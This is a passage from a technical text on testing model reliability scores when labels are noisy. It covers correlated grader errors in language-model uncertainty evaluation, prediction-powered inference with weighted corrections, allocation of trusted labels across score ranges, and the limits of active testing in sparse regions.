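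In the second case, the score is useless because the model is equally good in both groups, but the labels make it look valid. If the groups are the same size, the score's measured AUROC is 0.69 instead of 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.67 of the useful score in the earlier example with 10,000 predictions. This is the problem described earlier for oracles that are least accurate in sparse regions.

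In the third case, the label source repeats half of the model's mistakes, so the test misses them and a 40% error rate is measured as 20%. If the source repeated seven out of eight mistakes, both groups would have a measured error rate of 5%, and a very good score would look useless.

A tester who knows q and can assume independence can solve the formula for the true error rate:

$$e=\frac{m-q}{1-2q}.$$

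This formula gives the right answer in the first two cases. In the third, 20% of the labels for high-scoring inputs are wrong, and the formula turns the measured 20% into an error rate of zero. The general formula for two labels is m = e + q − 2s, where m is the measured error rate, e is the model's true error rate, q is the share of labels that are wrong, and s is the share of inputs on which the model and the label are both wrong. If the model is wrong 40% of the time and the labels are wrong 20% of the time, the measured rate can be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on s. Knowing how accurate the labels are is therefore not enough to correct the result.

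### Numerical labels

For a numerical label with error u, the average squared error in the test is

$$E\big[(\hat y-y-u)^2\big]=E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]+E\big[u^2\big]-2E\big[(\hat y-y)u\big],$$

where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction. If u averages zero and is independent of the model's error, the last term is zero, and the label error only adds its variance to the squared error, as with the radar altitudes in the previous section.

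If the errors are correlated, the last term can outweigh the added variance. Suppose a model's errors on isolated houses and those of an outside valuation service both average zero, with standard deviations of $100,000 for the model and $60,000 for the service. If the two are independent, the model's typical error appears to be $117,000. If they have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rely on the same few nearby sales, it appears to be only $63,000.

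### When the grader and the score share a bias

Researchers who test uncertainty scores for language models usually need an automatic grader to decide which answers are wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on answers from four language models to questions from four datasets, and repeated the test with seven graders. Both the measured AUROC of the scores and their ranking changed with the grader.

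The length of the answers was part of the reason. One common uncertainty score is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Each factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer has one of 0.36.

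Some graders also penalise length. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the reference found in the answer with the fraction of the answer found in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Earlier studies often counted anything below 0.5 as wrong, and with that threshold the grader would reject the longer answer. The uncertainty score would probably also rate that answer as less reliable, so the test would count a correct answer as a successfully detected error.

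Santilli and colleagues checked for this by using answer length as an uncertainty score. Length did about as well as real uncertainty scores with graders based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last with language-model judges. The researchers also had four people check each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with the human annotators, and the researchers recommend using these judges where possible, after comparing them with human labels on the same task.

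The human annotators had instructions to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their labels would repeat any mistake in the reference. A language-model judge can also share a bias with the score, especially if the same model produces both the judge's verdicts and the score. Some uncertainty scores are classifiers trained on a grader's verdicts, and testing them with the same grader gives them credit for learning its mistakes.

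Mistakes that have nothing to do with the score do less harm. Let a be the chance that an answer marked correct really is correct, and b the chance that an answer marked wrong really is wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the score among truly correct answers and among truly wrong ones, the derivation in the paper's appendix simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=\tfrac12+(a+b-1)\left(\text{true AUROC}-\tfrac12\right).$$

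The main text calls the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this situation, but the appendix correctly describes it as biased towards 0.5. The bias can be large if the model is seldom wrong. In the example with 10,000 predictions, the model is wrong 11% of the time. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of its answers, nearly half of the apparent errors are the grader's mistakes, and the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. However, the factor a + b − 1 is the same for every score tested on those answers, so as long as it is positive, the scores keep their order, apart from chance variation.

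If the grader's mistakes depend on the score, the order can change. With a density-based score, isolation can have the same effect as length does here, because it raises the score and may also make the label less reliable. The tester can check for this by collecting trusted labels in each score range and counting how often the grader's labels are wrong. In the second case above, a hundred trusted labels per group would reveal about 20 grader mistakes among the high scores and none among the low ones.

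### Adding back the difference

Prediction-powered inference uses trusted labels to correct an estimate from many cheap ones, without assuming that the cheap labels' mistakes are independent of the model's. For an error rate, the tester first calculates how often the model disagrees with the cheap labels. On a random sample of the same inputs, the tester then also collects trusted labels and measures the average difference between the two verdicts. Adding this difference to the first result gives

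$$\hat e=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(t_j-c_j).$$

Here c is 1 if the prediction disagrees with the cheap label and 0 otherwise, and t is defined the same way for the trusted label. The first sum covers N inputs with only cheap labels, and the second covers n inputs with both kinds.

In the second case above, the cheap labels give an error rate of 23% for high-scoring predictions. Among 100 of these inputs that also have trusted labels, the tester can expect the model to disagree with about 23 cheap labels but only five trusted ones. Adding the average difference of −18 points to the 23% estimate gives the correct rate of 5%.

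The correction removes the bias but adds noise. On about 20 of the 100 inputs, the cheap and trusted labels disagree about whether the model erred, and each disagreement moves the estimate by a point. Even with unlimited cheap labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points. Counting the model's errors on the 100 trusted labels alone would give a standard error of only 2.2 points. The ordinary correction would need about 350 trusted labels to match that.

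Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this weakness by giving the cheap labels a weight λ:

$$\hat e_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}t_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\right).$$

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the trusted labels. The term in brackets averages zero, so any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. If N is much larger than n, the best weight is the covariance of t and c divided by the variance of c, and the tester can estimate both from the trusted sample. The table shows the results of this method for the high-scoring group in each of the three cases, with 100 trusted labels and unlimited cheap ones.

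| | Independent mistakes, 10% | Independent mistakes, 20% | Half of the model's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Rate from cheap labels alone | 42% | 23% | 20% |
| Standard error, trusted labels alone | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error, ordinary correction | 3.2 points | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Best weight | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
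| Standard error, best weight | 3.0 points | 2.1 points | 3.9 points |

In the middle column, weighting avoids the loss but gains very little, since 100 trusted labels combined with the cheap ones are worth about 111 trusted labels alone. In the right-hand column, the source repeats the model's mistakes, but the correction still gives 40% on average because the trusted labels reveal the errors that the cheap ones miss. This makes the method safer than solving the formula for e.

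If the cheap labels' mistakes are independent of the model's, a more accurate model requires more accurate cheap labels for the ordinary correction to help. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, the correction is more precise than trusted labels alone as long as fewer than about 24% of the cheap labels are wrong. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is about 5%. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) also notes that the ordinary correction removes the bias in a language model's labels but may be no more precise than human labels alone, and therefore uses a weighted version.

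Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a weight estimated from the data is essentially never worse than either extreme. But their intervals rely on large-sample theory, and trusted samples in sparse regions may be small. With 20 trusted labels and a true error rate of 5%, the sample has a 36% chance of containing no model errors. The estimated weight is then zero, and the usual formula gives an error rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. An exact binomial interval on the trusted labels would be better, and would run from 0% to about 17%.

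The tester also has to correct each score range separately. If the two groups in the second case are equally large and the tester pools their trusted labels, the average correction is −9 points. Applying it to both groups changes 5% to −4%, which is impossible, and 23% to 14%. The 18-point gap between the groups, which comes entirely from the labels, remains.

Finally, errors in the trusted labels limit how accurate the result can be. If 2% of them are wrong at random, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 6.8%, no matter how many labels the tester collects. No trusted label exists for some query points, such as those at sea in the road network test.

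### Where to spend trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, so it matters which inputs receive them. To compare the error rates of two groups, the tester wants a small standard error for the difference between them. Without cheap labels, its square is

$$\frac{e_1(1-e_1)}{n_1}+\frac{e_2(1-e_2)}{n_2},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trusted labels. For a fixed total, this is smallest if each group receives labels in proportion to the square root of e(1 − e). For error rates of 5% and 40%, the square roots are 0.218 and 0.490, so the first group should receive about 31% of the labels and the second about 69%.

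The exact split of trusted labels between groups doesn't matter much. With 200 trusted labels, the best split gives a standard error of 5.0 points and an equal split gives 5.4. An equal split is therefore a sensible start if the error rates are unknown, and the tester can adjust it after the first few dozen labels. Giving the sparse group at least some labels matters much more, and random assignment can't ensure that.

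Even a careful allocation can leave out the sparse group if it is designed to estimate the overall error rate. Neyman allocation, the best method for estimating an overall average, assigns trusted labels to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose the second group is the area beyond distance 4 on the first section's bell curve, and the error rates are again 5% and 40%. The second group would then get less than one trusted label in 1,000.

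The tester can also split a group by whether the model agrees with the cheap label. In the second case, the model disagrees with it on 23% of the high-scoring inputs. Those inputs contain four-fifths of the model's real errors in that group, and the 77% where they agree contain the rest. The best plan is to use 50 of the 100 trusted labels on each part, then average the two error rates, weighted by the size of each part. This reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the weighted correction.

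Checking only the disagreements would take even less work, but the tester would find an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. In the third case, where the source repeats half of the model's mistakes, the same method would give 20% instead of 40%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, divide test questions into groups before anyone has labelled them. A smaller language model answers each question ten times, and the method groups questions by how much the ten answers vary. It then assigns labels in proportion to

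$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

where N_h is the number of questions in group h. To calculate p_h, the method finds the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and averages this share over the group's questions. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels than uniform random sampling for the same precision.

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the term in brackets between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to receive a label as any other. Each group's share of the labels therefore stays fairly close to its share of the questions, and much of the saving may come from the grouping itself. Someone testing a reliability score could use the method within each score range, but using it on the whole test set would again leave very few labels for a small, sparse group.

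### Active testing

Active testing goes further and gives each input its own chance of being labeled. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) fit a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model will probably make large errors. They then choose inputs at random, favoring those with a higher expected loss (a measure of error). A plain average over the chosen inputs would overstate the error rate, so they weight each loss to correct for the input's chance of selection.

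Suppose the tester draws M labels from a pool of N inputs, without choosing any input twice. If the input chosen at step m had probability q of being chosen at that step, its weight is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right).$$

If every remaining input has the same chance of being picked for labelling, every weight is 1. If the pool is large compared with the number of labels, an input with twice the average chance gets a weight of about one half, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets a weight of about 10. The weighted average is unbiased for any probabilities that give every remaining input some chance at each step.

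Choosing inputs in proportion to their true losses would be ideal, because a single label would then give the exact average loss. But the true losses can't be known without the labels, so the method depends on how closely the surrogate approximates them. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments with large image datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

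The surrogate needs to make different mistakes from the tested model. In an experiment with a network trained on only 250 images, selecting inputs by that network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. Using a random forest as the surrogate worked much better, and even beat surrogates of the same type as the tested network. On CIFAR-100, the tested network's uncertainty underestimated some of its largest losses by orders of magnitude, because the network was confident in wrong predictions. A group of separately trained networks avoided most of these mistakes.

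### When the surrogate is wrong in sparse regions

The surrogate is usually trained on much the same data as the tested model, so it may also be wrong with high confidence in sparse regions. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs includes 100 from a sparse region, where the model is wrong on 40. It is wrong on 495 of the others, so the overall error rate is 5.35%. The surrogate predicts no errors in the sparse region, so sampling based on its predictions alone would never select an input there. To keep the weights finite, the tester draws 10% of the sample uniformly from the whole pool, which gives each sparse input a tenth of the average chance of being selected.

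With 500 labels, the tester will draw an average of 0.5 inputs from the sparse region, compared with five under plain random sampling. About 82% of samples contain no errors from this region, so their estimates omit the 0.4 points it should contribute. In the rest, each error from the region has a weight of about 10 and adds two points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the tester will run the test only once and could not detect the problem from a typical sample.

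How well active testing works depends heavily on the surrogate. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), active testing reduced the error of the estimates by a median of 32% across four text datasets, several models and a range of budgets. But when Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to models that write out full answers, it did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which can become very large where the surrogate is confident and the tested model is not.

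*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) also found that random sampling beat ordinary active testing on two image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The paper's method uses cheap labels to correct the weighted average. From each chosen input's loss, it subtracts λ times the difference between that input's loss under the cheap label and the average cheap-label loss over the pool. This leaves less variation for the weights to magnify. Across four regression datasets and two image datasets, the method was more accurate than random sampling and ordinary active testing in nearly every comparison. The main exception was one image dataset, where the method with λ set to 1 did about as well as random sampling.

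Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest a fixed weight λ of 0.5 as a cautious choice. It should help if the correlation between the estimates from the true losses and those from the cheap losses exceeds 0.25, assuming that the two vary by similar amounts. In the second case above, the correlation between the trusted and cheap verdicts is 0.31, but the cheap ones vary almost twice as much. With random sampling and 100 trusted labels, a weight of 0.5 gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 from the trusted labels alone. The tester should therefore estimate the weight where there are enough trusted labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also offer a version that does this during the test.

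Wrong labels can also distort active testing. Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure, on a dataset of film reviews, when they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the surrogate to guide the test of a model of the same size. Of the 45 examples with the highest losses, 75% had the wrong label. A lower cutoff gave 136 examples, and 67% of those were mislabeled. When they removed all 136, active testing worked well again. Both models were probably confident in the correct answer, so the surrogate gave these examples a low chance of selection. When one was chosen anyway, its wrong label produced a very large loss, which received a large weight.

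Removing the examples was a good way to find the cause, but a tester should not do it routinely. About 45 of the 136 had correct labels, so they were confident mistakes by the model, which are the most important examples for testing a reliability score. Correcting the wrong labels and keeping all 136 examples would be better.

To test warnings in sparse regions, the tester can first divide the pool into ranges of reliability score and fix the number of trusted labels in each. Sampling uniformly within a range estimates its error rate directly, without weights. If a range contains enough inputs and the surrogate has proved accurate there, active testing may save some labels. Uniform sampling is safer in a range where nobody has checked the surrogate.
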